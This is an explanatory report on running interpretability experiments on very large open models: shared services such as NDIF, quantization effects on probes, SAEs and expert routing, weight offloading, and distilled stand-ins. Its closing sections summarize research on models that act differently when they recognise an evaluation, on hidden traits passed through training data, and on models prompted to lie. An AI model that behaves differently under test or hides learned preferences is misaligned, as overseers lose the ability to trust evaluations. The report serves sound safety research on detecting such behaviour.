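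Petals, an open-source system from 2023, shares a model without a central host. Volunteers each load a few layers on their own GPUs, and a user's text passes from one volunteer to the next. An average layer of Llama 3.1 405B takes about 6.4 GB at 16 bits, which fits on a good gaming GPU.

Petals is limited for interpretability because volunteers' computers don't run other people's experiment code. To patch a layer, a researcher has to receive the residual stream from the network, change it and send it back. Researchers can instead host that layer on their own machine, but the data still has to travel there.

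For a batch of 32 prompts with 20 tokens each, Llama 3.1 405B's residual stream at one layer takes 21 MB. Sending it both ways at 60 MB per second takes 0.7 seconds for each layer that the experiment changes. NDIF makes the change where the model runs. It can also calculate the result there, such as the difference between two tokens' scores, and return just one number per prompt.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested NDIF and Petals on a single GPU with a network connection of about 60 MB per second. The two were about equally fast when they only processed text and returned the final activations, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching. This result follows from the design and is easy to believe, although the same researchers built NDIF. They ran Petals on one private server, so they didn't test how it performs with many volunteers on slow or unreliable connections.

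Garcon is a system that Anthropic described in 2021 and uses for its own research. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, it lets researchers inspect and change large models on a remote cluster by running any code inside the model's program. This is very flexible, but each user needs a separate copy of the model because one person's code could interfere with another's. For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, ten users would need ten nodes, which a company with many GPUs can provide more easily than a university can.

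An intervention graph avoids the problem by restricting users to known operations on tensors. nnsight has since relaxed this restriction. NDIF (2025) announced in June that version 0.5 could run any code inside an experiment and no longer used stand-in objects to record operations. This gives researchers much of Garcon's flexibility, but a shared service that accepts arbitrary code has to isolate it in some other way, such as by running it in a restricted environment.

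### Who can use NDIF

NDIF is free for researchers. To use it, they install nnsight, register for a key and add the key to their code. Since October 2025 they have also been able to use Workbench, a website for exploring models as large as Llama 3.1 405B without programming.

The eligibility rules are less clear. NDIF's *The Fabric* limits the publicly funded computing to educational and research users who have a U.S. affiliation or a U.S. collaborator, but its *Get Started* describes all the hosted models as open for public use. A researcher outside the U.S. should probably expect to need an American partner. The software has no such limit, and its server code is public, so another country or university could install NDIF on its own machines.

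### Which models it hosts

In February 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, NDIF began hosting "DeepSeek R1 8B and 70B" for ARBOR, a multi-lab collaboration on reasoning models. DeepSeek's models of these sizes are Llama models that it trained on R1's answers, so they are not R1 itself.

In September 2025, NDIF announced that a future release would let users load any model from Hugging Face. It took applications until 1 October for a pilot of this "hot-swapping", which also covered checkpoints, or copies of a model saved at different stages of training. By April 2026, NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* described on-demand loading, including checkpoints, as part of the service.

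The same page named four models. Llama 3.1 405B was by far the largest, and the others were OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J and an image generator. NDIF's instructions for new users, also from the spring, listed various sizes of Llama 3.1 and "DeepSeek-R1 models" but did not specify whether these included the full R1.

An unofficial copy of NDIF's home page from June 2026, *Cracking open AI's black box*, lists Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot" and Llama 3.1 405B and the 671-billion-parameter R1 as "warm". Presumably, hot models are always loaded and warm ones load on request. This copy is weaker evidence than NDIF's own site, and the live list, which is on a separate status page, may have changed since.

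The copy also lists the hardware as one node with eight H200s and six nodes with four A40s each. The A40 is an older GPU with 48 GB of memory, so four can hold Llama 3.1 70B at 16 bits. The two largest models need the H200 node, which can hold either one at its published precision but not both at once.

Switching between them would take a few minutes. In the benchmarks, Llama 3.1 70B loaded at about 3.2 GB per second, and at that speed the 405B model would take a little over four minutes. That wait is acceptable at the start of a day's work, but it would be a nuisance if two groups needed different models and took turns every half hour.

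### Why the hosted models age

If the June list was complete, NDIF's largest models dated from July 2024 and January 2025. Developers had released much more capable open-weight models by June, and they released several larger ones in the second half of 2026.

Hardware explains part of the delay. Kimi K3 is too large for one H200 node, but other recent models would fit. GLM-5.3 takes about 753 GB at its published precision and the 4-bit version of Ergo takes 626 GB, so either would leave several hundred gigabytes for experiments.

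The other part is engineering, because someone has to adapt the service to each new architecture and number format. In March 2026, NDIF listed three software engineers on its team. vLLM has hundreds of contributors and only has to run models quickly, while NDIF also has to keep every internal value accessible. On-demand loading may help by letting researchers try a new model without waiting for the team to select it, but it doesn't add memory or support for more formats.

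A slower pace lets many groups study the same model for a year or two, so they can check one another's results and reuse probes and dictionaries. But findings about Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that wasn't trained to reason at length before answering, may not hold for the sparse reasoning models that people now use.

### Jobs that are too large to share

The service works best for experiments that send and return little data. Training a probe is a good example, because the vectors for ten thousand texts at one layer of R1 total 143 MB, which would download in about two and a half seconds at 60 MB per second. Even the vectors from all 61 layers would download in less than two and a half minutes.

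Collecting activations for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) requires much larger downloads. A billion tokens produce 14 TB of activations for one layer of R1, which would take nearly three days to download at the same speed. The eight billion tokens in the earlier example would take 22 days, and the researcher would need 115 TB of disk space.

A researcher could avoid the download by training the SAE on NDIF's machines. nnsight allows this, because a session can create and train new parameters. But the job would occupy the model for too long. One node would take about 159 hours, or nearly a week, to process eight billion tokens at the speed Goodfire reached with its own software. NDIF runs models as PyTorch code, which is usually much slower, and at an eighth of Goodfire's speed the job would take 53 days. NDIF has only one node that can hold R1, so nobody else could use the model during that time.

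Groups that want a dictionary for a very large model will therefore still have to rent a node to train one or use one that someone else has trained. A shared service is useful once the dictionary exists. An SAE for one layer of R1 takes about 1.9 GB, so NDIF could keep one in memory beside the model, and many users could then read and steer its features with small requests.

Some analyses, such as a patching map of 6,100 runs, are feasible on a shared service but can be slow or disruptive to other users. If the researcher sends every run separately, a delay of 0.4 seconds per request adds about 40 minutes. Running them all in one session avoids this delay but blocks the queue. Ranking locations by gradient first and patching only the top 50 disrupts other users much less.

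It is hard to tell how much research on large models NDIF has made possible. According to the unofficial copy of its home page, more than 110 published papers use NDIF or nnsight. But nnsight also runs on a researcher's own computer, so many of these papers may have studied small models without using the service.

### Public services for text

Public computing centres also run large models for researchers without giving them access to activations. The National Science Foundation supports the National Research Platform, a computing network for American universities that offers models through an API. The platform's documentation includes ready-made settings for coding assistants such as Claude Code, and its fair-use policy limits how many requests a user can send to each model at once.

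NRP's *Available Models* listed 11 models in May 2026. The largest with general support had 397 billion parameters. NRP was also evaluating GLM-5, with 744 billion parameters, and a Kimi model with one trillion. Both were newer and larger than the full R1, the largest model NDIF listed for internal analysis.

Text services can still save an interpretability group some money. For example, a group could use one to generate a large set of reasoning texts, then run those texts through its own copy of the same model to collect activations.

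NRP also lets users run their own models with vLLM or SGLang. In principle, a group could install vLLM-Lens on its own copy of a model and read the activations. The group would need enough GPUs for the whole model, as it would on a rented machine, and could not share the cost with other users.

### Dependence on one grant

NSF announced a $9 million grant for NDIF. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a commercial copy of the federal award record, lists the grant period as May 2024 to April 2028. NSF had committed $6.2 million of the grant by August 2025.

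The full grant averages $2.25 million a year over four years. That would rent about five H200 nodes at AWS's reservation rates, with nothing left for staff. The project also pays for software development and a training programme with a network of 63 universities and colleges. It can host large models only because NCSA provides the machines. According to NDIF's pages, its GPUs come from the centre's Delta cluster, while NCSA lists the related DeltaAI cluster as the partner.

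If nobody renews NDIF's grant, researchers could lose the service in 2028. Because nnsight is open source, they could still run the same code on any machine that can hold the model, but most users came to NDIF because they don't have such a machine.

Bau intended the NSF service as a pilot. He imagined several providers using the same interface, including companies that would let outsiders study secret models without handing over the weights. A provider could limit how much data leaves its servers, so that copying the weights piece by piece would take months or years. Such a limit is practical only if experiments return small results, as the three-neuron example does. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also encouraged commercial providers to adopt the approach, and noted that NDIF gave no access to closed models.

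## Running the model at lower precision or from slower memory

A group that cannot get a large node, or whose job is too long for a shared service, can try to run the model on less hardware through quantization or offloading. Quantization stores the model's numbers with fewer bits. This changes the model slightly, so findings from the smaller copy may not hold for the original. Offloading keeps the weights in cheaper memory outside the GPU and fetches them as needed, which leaves the model unchanged but can make it very slow.

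### How quantization works

Take four weights from a matrix: 0.12, −0.31, 0.04 and 0.70. In the simplest 4-bit scheme, the software chooses a scale that maps the largest weight to 7, divides every weight by the scale and rounds the result to a whole number:

scale = 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.10

restored weight = scale × round(weight ÷ scale)

| Original weight | Divided by scale | Stored integer | Restored weight | Error at 4 bits | Error at 8 bits |
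|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.02 | +0.001 |
| −0.31 | −3.1 | −3 | −0.30 | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.001 |
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

The rounding error is at most 0.05, half the scale. At 8 bits, the largest weight maps to 127 instead of 7, so the maximum error is about 18 times smaller.

A layer adds up many products of weights and activations, and the errors partly cancel. For the input (2, 1, −1, 0.5), the original weights give 0.24 and the restored ones 0.25. The cancellation is incomplete, though, and the remaining error carries into the next layer.

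One large weight makes rounding coarser for every weight that shares its scale, so practical 4-bit schemes give each small block of weights, often 128, its own scale. AWQ also uses activations to find the weights that matter most, GPTQ adjusts weights to compensate for rounding errors, and NF4 spaces its 16 possible values to suit the usual distribution of weights.

### Why outlier activations cause trouble

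Weight-only quantization restores the weights to 16 bits before using them and leaves the activations at 16 bits. The label W4A16, for example, means 4-bit stored weights and 16-bit activations. A W4A4 scheme also rounds the activations to 4 bits so that the GPU can multiply in low precision, which is faster.

Activations are harder to round than weights because a few of them can be far larger than the rest. *PLoQ* (2026), a paper on 4-bit activations, gives the usual step size for a token:

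step = (largest value − smallest value) ÷ 15

For a vector with the values 0.9, −0.4 and 0.2, the rounding step is 0.09, and all three remain distinct. If the vector also contains an outlier of 60, the step becomes 4.0, and the three small values round to the same number, which erases any information in their differences. Engineers reduce this loss by rotating the vector, which spreads the outlier over many entries, or by keeping some directions at 8 bits.

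The key-value cache has the same problem. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) measured how much a 3-bit cache disturbed the direction that represents refusal in two 7-billion-parameter models. The error along this direction was 7.50 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.91 in Mistral-7B, and the paper traces the difference to outliers in Qwen's early layers.

A researcher who only needs the weights to fit in memory can avoid both problems by quantizing only the weights and keeping the cache at 16 bits. The saved activations then have full precision, although they come from a slightly altered model.

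### Probes and steering vectors

Research on the internals of quantized models is recent, and *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) still calls it "preliminary". The results for probes and steering are mostly reassuring.

In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) tested models of up to 72 billion parameters, quantized to 4 and 2 bits, on true and false statements. When prompted to lie, the models often gave false answers, but probes at each layer showed that the quantized copies still represented which statements were true, as the originals did. The choice of quantization method sometimes mattered more than the number of bits. On pairs of statements joined by "and", the original Qwen2.5-14B was right 92% of the time, a 4-bit GPTQ copy 93%, and a 4-bit AWQ copy 74%.

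Researchers can also train a probe on the quantized copy itself. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), probes on quantized 7- and 8-billion-parameter models detected false statements in ordinary language with at least 80% accuracy.

Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, computed steering vectors separately at 16, 8 and 4 bits for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared the vectors' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The 8-bit vectors had similarities of 0.989 to 0.998 with the 16-bit vectors, or angles of 4 to 9 degrees. The 4-bit (NF4) vectors had similarities of 0.945 to 0.990, or angles of 8 to 19 degrees. Llama's vectors changed direction the most and Gemma's the least.

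They also tested whether steering reduces a quantized model's ability more than the original's. For three of the models, they steered each copy towards a more positive or negative tone until its tone had shifted by a comparable amount, then measured the loss of accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At 8 bits, the average loss differed from that of the originals by one percentage point, with a 90% interval entirely within their three-point margin for equivalence. The 4-bit result was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

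This experiment doesn't show whether a vector from the original model works on the copy, because they recomputed each vector on the copy they steered. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) tested whether steering transfers this way, using a more elaborate method that fits a map to move different groups of activations in different directions. Steering against toxic text still worked at both 8 bits and 4 bits (NF4). At 8 bits, refitting the map on the quantized model changed its average push by 2% to 3%, no more than refitting it on the original did. NF4 moved the models' average activations by 7% to 11%, so refitting is a sensible precaution at 4 bits.

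### Sparse features and benchmark scores

The least reassuring results concern sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) took SAEs trained on two small models at full precision and applied them to quantized copies of those models. For each feature, Duan computed the correlation between its activations in the full-precision and quantized models on the same tokens. Duan counted a feature as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9 and as damaged if it was below 0.5.

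| Bits per weight | Pythia-70M: survived | Gemma 2 2B: survived | Gemma 2 2B: damaged | Gemma 2 2B: change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 99% | 0% | +3% |
| 7 | 86% | 81% | 0% | −6% |
| 6 | 62% | 51% | 0% | +4% |
| 5 | 38% | 28% | 6% | +18% |
| 4 | 15% | 12% | 55% | +46% |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved while 19% of its features fell below the threshold for survival. Good scores on output tests therefore don't guarantee that features keep their meaning. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) makes a similar point about rounding activations.

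An ordinary 4-bit copy is probably less risky than the 4-bit row suggests. Duan used the simple scheme from the example above, with one scale for a whole channel of weights, and few people would use a copy whose perplexity had risen by 46%. Gemma's original perplexity in this test was also strangely high, at 459 under one protocol and 46 under another, which makes the improvement at 7 bits hard to interpret. This problem affects the comparison of features less, since it used identical tokens for both versions, but the comparison needs repeating with AWQ or GPTQ on a larger model.

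When Gemma was quantized to 6 bits, 92% of the quarter of its features with the highest peak activations survived, compared with 5% of the quarter with the lowest. Researchers can therefore use peak activations to predict which features they can trust in a quantized copy before running it.

Quantization can also lower a model's scores while leaving the directions of its steering vectors nearly the same. In Bhandari and Wade's tests without steering, Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 55% at 16 bits to 37% in NF4, yet its steering vectors barely changed direction. They describe the other three models as staying within four points, although their figures for Gemma range from 77% to 82%. A researcher who studies how a model solves a problem should therefore check that the quantized copy can still solve it.

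### Neurons and experts

*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) examined individual neurons in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Quantization hardly changed the proportion of neurons that stayed close to zero on all the test data. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, the proportion was 23.4% at both 16 and 4 bits.

There were larger changes in which neurons mattered for the model's predictions, as measured with a gradient method. In the three layers examined in Mistral-7B, the number of important neurons fell from 1,487 at 16 bits to 1,113 at 4 bits. In Phi-2, it rose from 966 to 1,104. These totals don't show how many of the same neurons remained important.

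In mixture-of-experts models, a small error can also change which experts the router selects. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) measured this in OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, both of which select eight experts per token. At 4 bits, the set of selected experts changed in 40% to 57% of cases, counting each layer and token separately, even though the routers kept 16-bit weights. The choices are often very close, with the last selected expert scoring only 5% to 8% above the first rejected one in the median case.

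A swap at this boundary replaces the lowest-weighted of the eight experts, so it should matter less than one would expect from the percentages. Forcing the 4-bit models to use the original routing removed only 7% to 15% of the changes in their decisions. At 8 bits, routing accounted for 48% to 66% of the changes.

Gu (2026), in *Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It*, ran a similar experiment with a simulated 4-bit key-value cache. Gu compared the prediction loss L of three runs:

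share due to routing = (L quantized − L quantized with original routing) ÷ (L quantized − L original)

In OLMoE-1B-7B this share was about 31%, with a 95% interval of 20% to 41%. The net effect of routing was small because larger changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. In DeepSeek-MoE-16B, some changes of expert added 0.204 to the average loss, while others reduced it by 0.182. A model's score may therefore stay almost the same while many tokens go to different experts. Researchers who label or patch experts should run the model at its published precision.

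*The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs* (2026) argues for spreading extra precision over the whole model rather than trying to protect a finding by keeping a few important layers at 8 bits. The paper used activation patching and other methods to look for the source of damage from 4-bit quantization in nine models of up to 8 billion parameters.

### A test on DeepSeek-V3

These experiments all used models with fewer than 100 billion parameters, but *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) studied 4-bit copies of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (one trillion) on a workstation with three or four H200s. Renting that hardware would cost $18 to $27 an hour at AWS's per-GPU reservation rates.

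Researchers asked models questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" and put meaningless dots between the question and the answer. The models answered more accurately with the dots. The researchers used the logit lens to turn residual-stream vectors into words, and found the first number at the early dots and the second at later ones. When the model was right, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer.

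They then tested whether the model uses this information. In a simpler task with one fact to recall, they copied the cache entries at the dots from one question into another. The first question's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the model's predictions for the second.

A repeat of the logit-lens analysis on DeepSeek's official 8-bit weights tested whether the hidden numbers came from rounding. The table covers questions the model answered correctly.

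| How often the analysis recovered both hidden numbers | 4-bit copy | Official 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| Among the two highest-ranked numbers | 34.0% | 28.6% |
| Among the ten highest-ranked numbers | 63.1% | 63.6% |
| In the two best guesses of a language model reading the decoded words | 82.4% | 86.6% |

The 4-bit figures come from 244 questions, so gaps of four or five points could be due to chance. The first number and the sum were clearest at the same positions in both versions, but the position where the second number was clearest moved by four.

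This is good evidence that 4-bit weights preserve information that stands out clearly in the residual stream of a very large model, and it fits Duan's finding that strong features survive best. But Brauer and colleagues made the comparison for only one task and one model, and didn't repeat the cache experiments on the 8-bit weights. The work discussed here includes no comparable test of SAE features, steering vectors or routing at this size.

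### Models released at low precision

If the developer releases a model in low precision, that version is the original, and findings about it apply directly to what people use. DeepSeek trained V3 in FP8 and published only FP8 weights. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 with the experts in MXFP4. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 with the experts in 4-bit integers.

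OpenAI and Moonshot AI used quantization-aware training, in which the model makes predictions with rounded weights while the training software updates more precise copies of them. The model therefore learns weights that still work well after rounding.

Inkling and Ergo each have official 16-bit and 4-bit versions. A researcher can save memory by studying the 4-bit version, but then needs to check any claim about "Inkling" as a whole on the 16-bit version too.

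The precision that people actually use matters most when researchers study a small change from fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.12 to 0.14. With a scale of 0.10, both values round to 0.10 and the change disappears. A move from 0.14 to 0.16 becomes a move from 0.10 to 0.20, five times too large. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) measures how much of such a change remains after quantization:

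share remaining = ⟨d_Q, d⟩ ÷ ⟨d, d⟩

Here d is the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights, d_Q is the same difference after quantizing both, and the brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The paper applies this to a preference that a model learned from training data with no mention of it, and finds that quantization changed the preference. Checking a 16-bit model for hidden traits might therefore give a different result than checking the 4-bit version that users receive.

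Further quantization also saves less memory when a model is released at low precision. A 2-bit copy of Kimi K3 would still take about 700 GB. Fu and colleagues' results suggest it would be a riskier substitute than a 4-bit copy of a 16-bit model. On statements joined by "or", Llama 3 70B scored 91% at both 16 and 4 bits, but 69% at 2 bits.

### Gradients through low-precision weights

Rounding complicates training the weights because it is a step function, with zero slope almost everywhere. Gradient attribution avoids this problem because it keeps the weights fixed. If a layer computes y = Ŵx with restored weights Ŵ, the gradient of y with respect to x is Ŵ. In the earlier example, the four inputs have gradients of 0.10, −0.30, 0.00 and 0.70 instead of 0.12, −0.31, 0.04 and 0.70. The third input appears to have no influence because its weight rounded to zero.

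If the software also rounds activations, the true gradient is zero nearly everywhere, so researchers usually treat the rounding step as if it had a slope of 1, which is another approximation. Schemes that round only the weights avoid this problem.

Gradient-based analysis works in practice on quantized models. Singh and Sajjad ran theirs on 4-bit and 8-bit models with ordinary PyTorch tools. On a much larger scale, Brauer and colleagues fitted a Jacobian lens to the 4-bit DeepSeek-V3. This lens reads a layer by estimating how small changes there would affect the last layer, so it needs derivatives through all the layers in between. They fitted it for 60 layers with 100 prompts, and its accuracy was within two points of the ordinary logit lens.

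Lower precision also frees memory for the backward pass. The 4-bit DeepSeek-V3 took up 330 to 390 GB across three GPUs, less than a third of its size at 16 bits. On eight H100s, the 4-bit copy would leave at least 186 GB, enough for about 10,000 tokens if each needs the 17.5 MB assumed earlier. The researcher still needs software that can compute gradients with the 4-bit format being used.

The same applies to training SAEs and other small networks on a quantized model. Their own weights can stay at 16 or 32 bits, because only the frozen large model has to be quantized to fit in memory.

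### Streaming weights from main memory or disk

Offloading keeps the published weights in the computer's main memory, or on disk, and copies them to the GPU one layer at a time. A current GPU's connection to main memory carries about 64 GB per second in each direction. One pass through DeepSeek-R1's 671 GB of weights therefore takes at least

671 ÷ 64 = 10.5 seconds.

A large batch makes this delay acceptable. A layer of R1 takes up about 11 GB, so an 80 GB GPU can hold one layer while loading the next and still have room for tens of thousands of tokens. With 32,768 tokens per pass, the connection allows about 3,100 tokens per second. Goodfire's speed works out at 1,750 tokens per second per GPU. At that speed, computation would be the bottleneck, and one GPU would process the two million tokens for a probe in about 19 minutes.

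A researcher with prepared texts can run all of them through one layer before loading the next, so the weights cross the connection only once. Between layers, the software has to store the residual stream for every token, which takes 29 GB for two million tokens. Loading the weights only once also makes it practical to keep them on disk. A fast solid-state drive reads about 7 GB per second, so it would take 96 seconds to read the whole model.

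Generation is much slower, because each new token needs another pass.

| Task | Data moved | From main memory | From disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over a large batch | 671 GB | 10.5 seconds | 96 seconds |
| 500-token answer, all weights for each token | 336 TB | 87 minutes | 13 hours |
| 500-token answer, only selected experts | 18.5 TB | 5 minutes | 44 minutes |

The last row assumes the software waits for each router's output and then fetches only the 37 billion active parameters. Keeping the attention layers on the GPU could save more time, since every token uses them. Generating many answers together helps less than it would in a dense model. Each step with 100 prompts would use about 96% of the experts, by the formula given earlier, so almost the whole model would have to cross the connection to produce 100 new tokens.

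### Computing experts on the CPU

Text generation is faster when the experts stay in main memory and the CPU does their arithmetic. The GPU handles attention, and only small activation vectors have to move between it and the CPU. KTransformers, an open-source program from Tsinghua University, works this way.

In February 2025, developers of the inference software KTransformers reported running a 4-bit DeepSeek-R1 with 382 GB of main memory and 14 GB of GPU memory. It generated about 9 to 14 tokens per second, so a 500-token answer would take roughly 35 to 60 seconds. The fastest setting is unsuitable for studying the model because it used six experts per token instead of eight, which changes the computation.

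Reading prompts was faster, at up to about 255 tokens per second with all eight experts. At that rate, two million tokens would still take more than two hours, compared with 19 minutes when streaming the weights to one GPU. Streaming is therefore better for processing large amounts of stored text, though the CPU is better for generating a few answers.

### Which analyses become possible

The table gives rough estimates for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1. The streaming column assumes one GPU running at an eighth the speed of Goodfire's node, and the CPU column uses the KTransformers speeds.

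| Analysis | 4-bit copy on three or four H200s | Original weights streamed to one GPU | 4-bit copy with experts on the CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe (2 million stored tokens) | Practical | About 19 minutes | About 2 hours |
| Steering and reading the answers | Practical; compute the vector on the copy | At least 5 minutes per answer | About a minute per answer |
| Patching map (6,100 runs of 100 tokens) | Practical | About 6 minutes in large batches | About 40 minutes |
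| Gradient attribution | Practical with suitable software | Possible, but the weights must cross the connection at least twice | Needs special code |
| Labelling or patching experts | Risky, because routing changes | Possible with stored text | Risky, because routing changes |
| SAE data (8 billion tokens) | Slow, and weak features may differ | About 53 days | About a year |

Streaming is the cheapest way to run a probe or patching experiment on the unaltered weights. The computer needs over 700 GB of main memory or a fast disk, and the researcher may have to write the code that loads and runs each layer in turn. Researchers could use existing hooks for most of the remaining work, because each layer runs on a single GPU and its residual stream isn't split across devices.

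A group can also combine precisions when patching. *PAHQ* (2025) uses mixed precision to speed up automated circuit discovery, which involves many patching runs. With a very large model, a group could map all 6,100 locations on a 4-bit copy, then rent a node for an hour and repeat the 50 patches with the largest effects on the published weights. That would cost about $50 and would show directly whether the result depends on the rounding.

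## Distilled and smaller models as stand-ins

Many researchers study a smaller or distilled model as a stand-in for the large one. The 8-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 takes up 16 GB at 16 bits and fits on a good gaming GPU, while R1 takes up 671 GB. But unlike a quantized copy, which is the same network with slightly altered weights, the small model is a different network, so a finding about its internals may not hold for R1.

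### How DeepSeek made its distilled models

In distillation, a smaller model (the student) trains on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). Sometimes the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. DeepSeek used a simpler method, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1*. It fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples that it had prepared with R1, roughly three-quarters of them reasoning texts. For an example with tokens y₁ to y_T, the training loss is:

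loss = −Σ log p_student(yₜ | prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The loss falls when the student assigns a higher probability to each token of the example. It does not compare the student's activations with the teacher's. The students also did not go through the reinforcement learning that taught R1 to reason, so they learned only from the finished texts.

The table compares R1 with four of the six students. The scores are DeepSeek's own, from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

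| Model | Starting model | Layers | Residual stream | Experts per MoE layer | Weights | AIME score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 61 | 7,168 | 256 | 671 GB | 79.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama 3.3 70B | 80 | 8,192 | None | 140 GB | 70.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5 32B | 64 | 5,120 | None | 65 GB | 72.6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 4,096 | None | 16 GB | 50.4% |
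| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 28 | 3,584 | None | 15 GB | 55.5% |

Even a student that matched R1's outputs perfectly could have different internals. Suppose a model computes its output scores as Uh, where h is the final residual-stream vector and U the output matrix. A second model could store the rotated vector Rh and use the matrix URᵀ. Its scores would be identical for every text, because

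URᵀ · Rh = Uh.

A probe w from the first model would still fail on the second, because it would compute w·Rh instead of w·h. Researchers with activations from both models can correct for a rotation, but not for a difference in method. One model might add two numbers digit by digit, while another combines a rough estimate of the sum with an exact last digit. Both could give the right answers, but activation patching would find different steps in each.

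### Studies of R1's reasoning that used distilled models

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, trained an SAE on one layer of R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They looked for features that fired more strongly around words typical of reasoning, such as "alternatively". Turning up some of these features made the model's reasoning about 20% longer and raised its benchmark scores by about 2%. They also compared the model with versions that hadn't been trained on reasoning, and concluded that the features appear only in models that can reason. Because these results cover only one layer of a dense Llama model, they don't show whether R1 has the same features or where it computes them.

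When features are selected by the words around them, some supposed reasoning features may only detect vocabulary. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tested this by inserting a few of the words associated with a feature into text that contained no reasoning, which often activated the feature. The same problem could affect an SAE for the full R1, because R1's reasoning texts use the same words.

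Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied several R1-Distill models in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*. They collected the models' reasoning on 500 tasks and marked where a model expressed uncertainty, made up an example to test an idea, or backtracked. They computed a steering vector for each behaviour. Adding or subtracting the vector made the behaviour more or less frequent in both Qwen-based and Llama-based models. The agreement between the two families is encouraging, but all these models learned from text generated by the same teacher, R1. R1 itself had no such teacher, so it may organise the behaviour differently.

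In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a direction in Llama 3.1 8B, the starting model for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, that made the distilled model backtrack when they added it to the residual stream. Adding it to the original Llama didn't have this effect, so distillation seems to have given a new use to something Llama already represented. R1 started from DeepSeek-V3, which may have had different representations to build on.

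Goodfire's SAEs for the full R1 also contain backtracking features. The full and distilled models thus both have internal signals for backtracking, but these signals may not arise in the same way or have the same effects. Anyone with one GPU could test whether the distilled models share the unusual steering effects that Goodfire saw in R1.

Dense distilled models have no routers or experts, so researchers can't use them to study those components. A small MoE model, such as OLMoE-1B-7B, is a better stand-in here, even though it has no connection to R1.

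### Moving a finding from one model to another

A steering vector from R1-Distill-Llama-8B has 4,096 numbers, and R1's residual stream has 7,168, so researchers can't simply add one to the other. They can instead run the same texts through both models and fit a map between the saved activations:

h_large ≈ A·h_small + b

A steering vector v in the small model then corresponds to Av in the large one, because the constant b cancels out:

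[A(h + v) + b] − [Ah + b] = Av

Alan Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, using smaller and larger models from the same families. The transferred probes and steering vectors kept much of their effectiveness. Starting from a transferred SAE also cut the compute needed to train one on the larger model by about half. This is some of the best evidence that models of different sizes represent information in similar ways. However, all their models were far smaller than R1, and mapping between dense models of one family is easier than mapping from a dense Llama to a DeepSeek MoE model.

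Fitting the map requires a fairly small number of activations from the large model. At the speed Goodfire reached with Kimi K2 Thinking, an eight-GPU node would process a million tokens in 71 seconds, and for a model of R1's width, one layer's activations on those tokens would take 14 GB. Llama and DeepSeek divide text into tokens differently, so the researcher would also have to match positions in the text, for example by using only the last token of each word.

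Transfer is easier between two versions of the same network. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* describes a model that researchers trained to behave differently when it recognised an evaluation. For example, it learned to add type hints to Python code during tests but not in ordinary use. A steering vector computed from the model before this training still made the trained model act as if it were in ordinary use. The two versions shared an architecture and most of their training, unlike R1 and its distilled students.

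An experiment on hidden traits suggests that a shared starting model matters a great deal. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a student on them. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. The effect disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. If so, R1's students should have picked up what its texts express, but probably not traits that the texts carry only as subtle statistical patterns. A safety researcher who studied a student in place of R1 could easily miss a hidden preference in R1.

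Steering effects also vary between models that appear similar. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) used probes to find activations related to recognising a test in several open-weight reasoning models, then steered the models towards or away from that recognition. The size and even the direction of the effect on safety-related behaviour differed between models. Researchers therefore can't use a result from one stand-in to predict whether a larger model will become more or less compliant when it is made less aware of a test.

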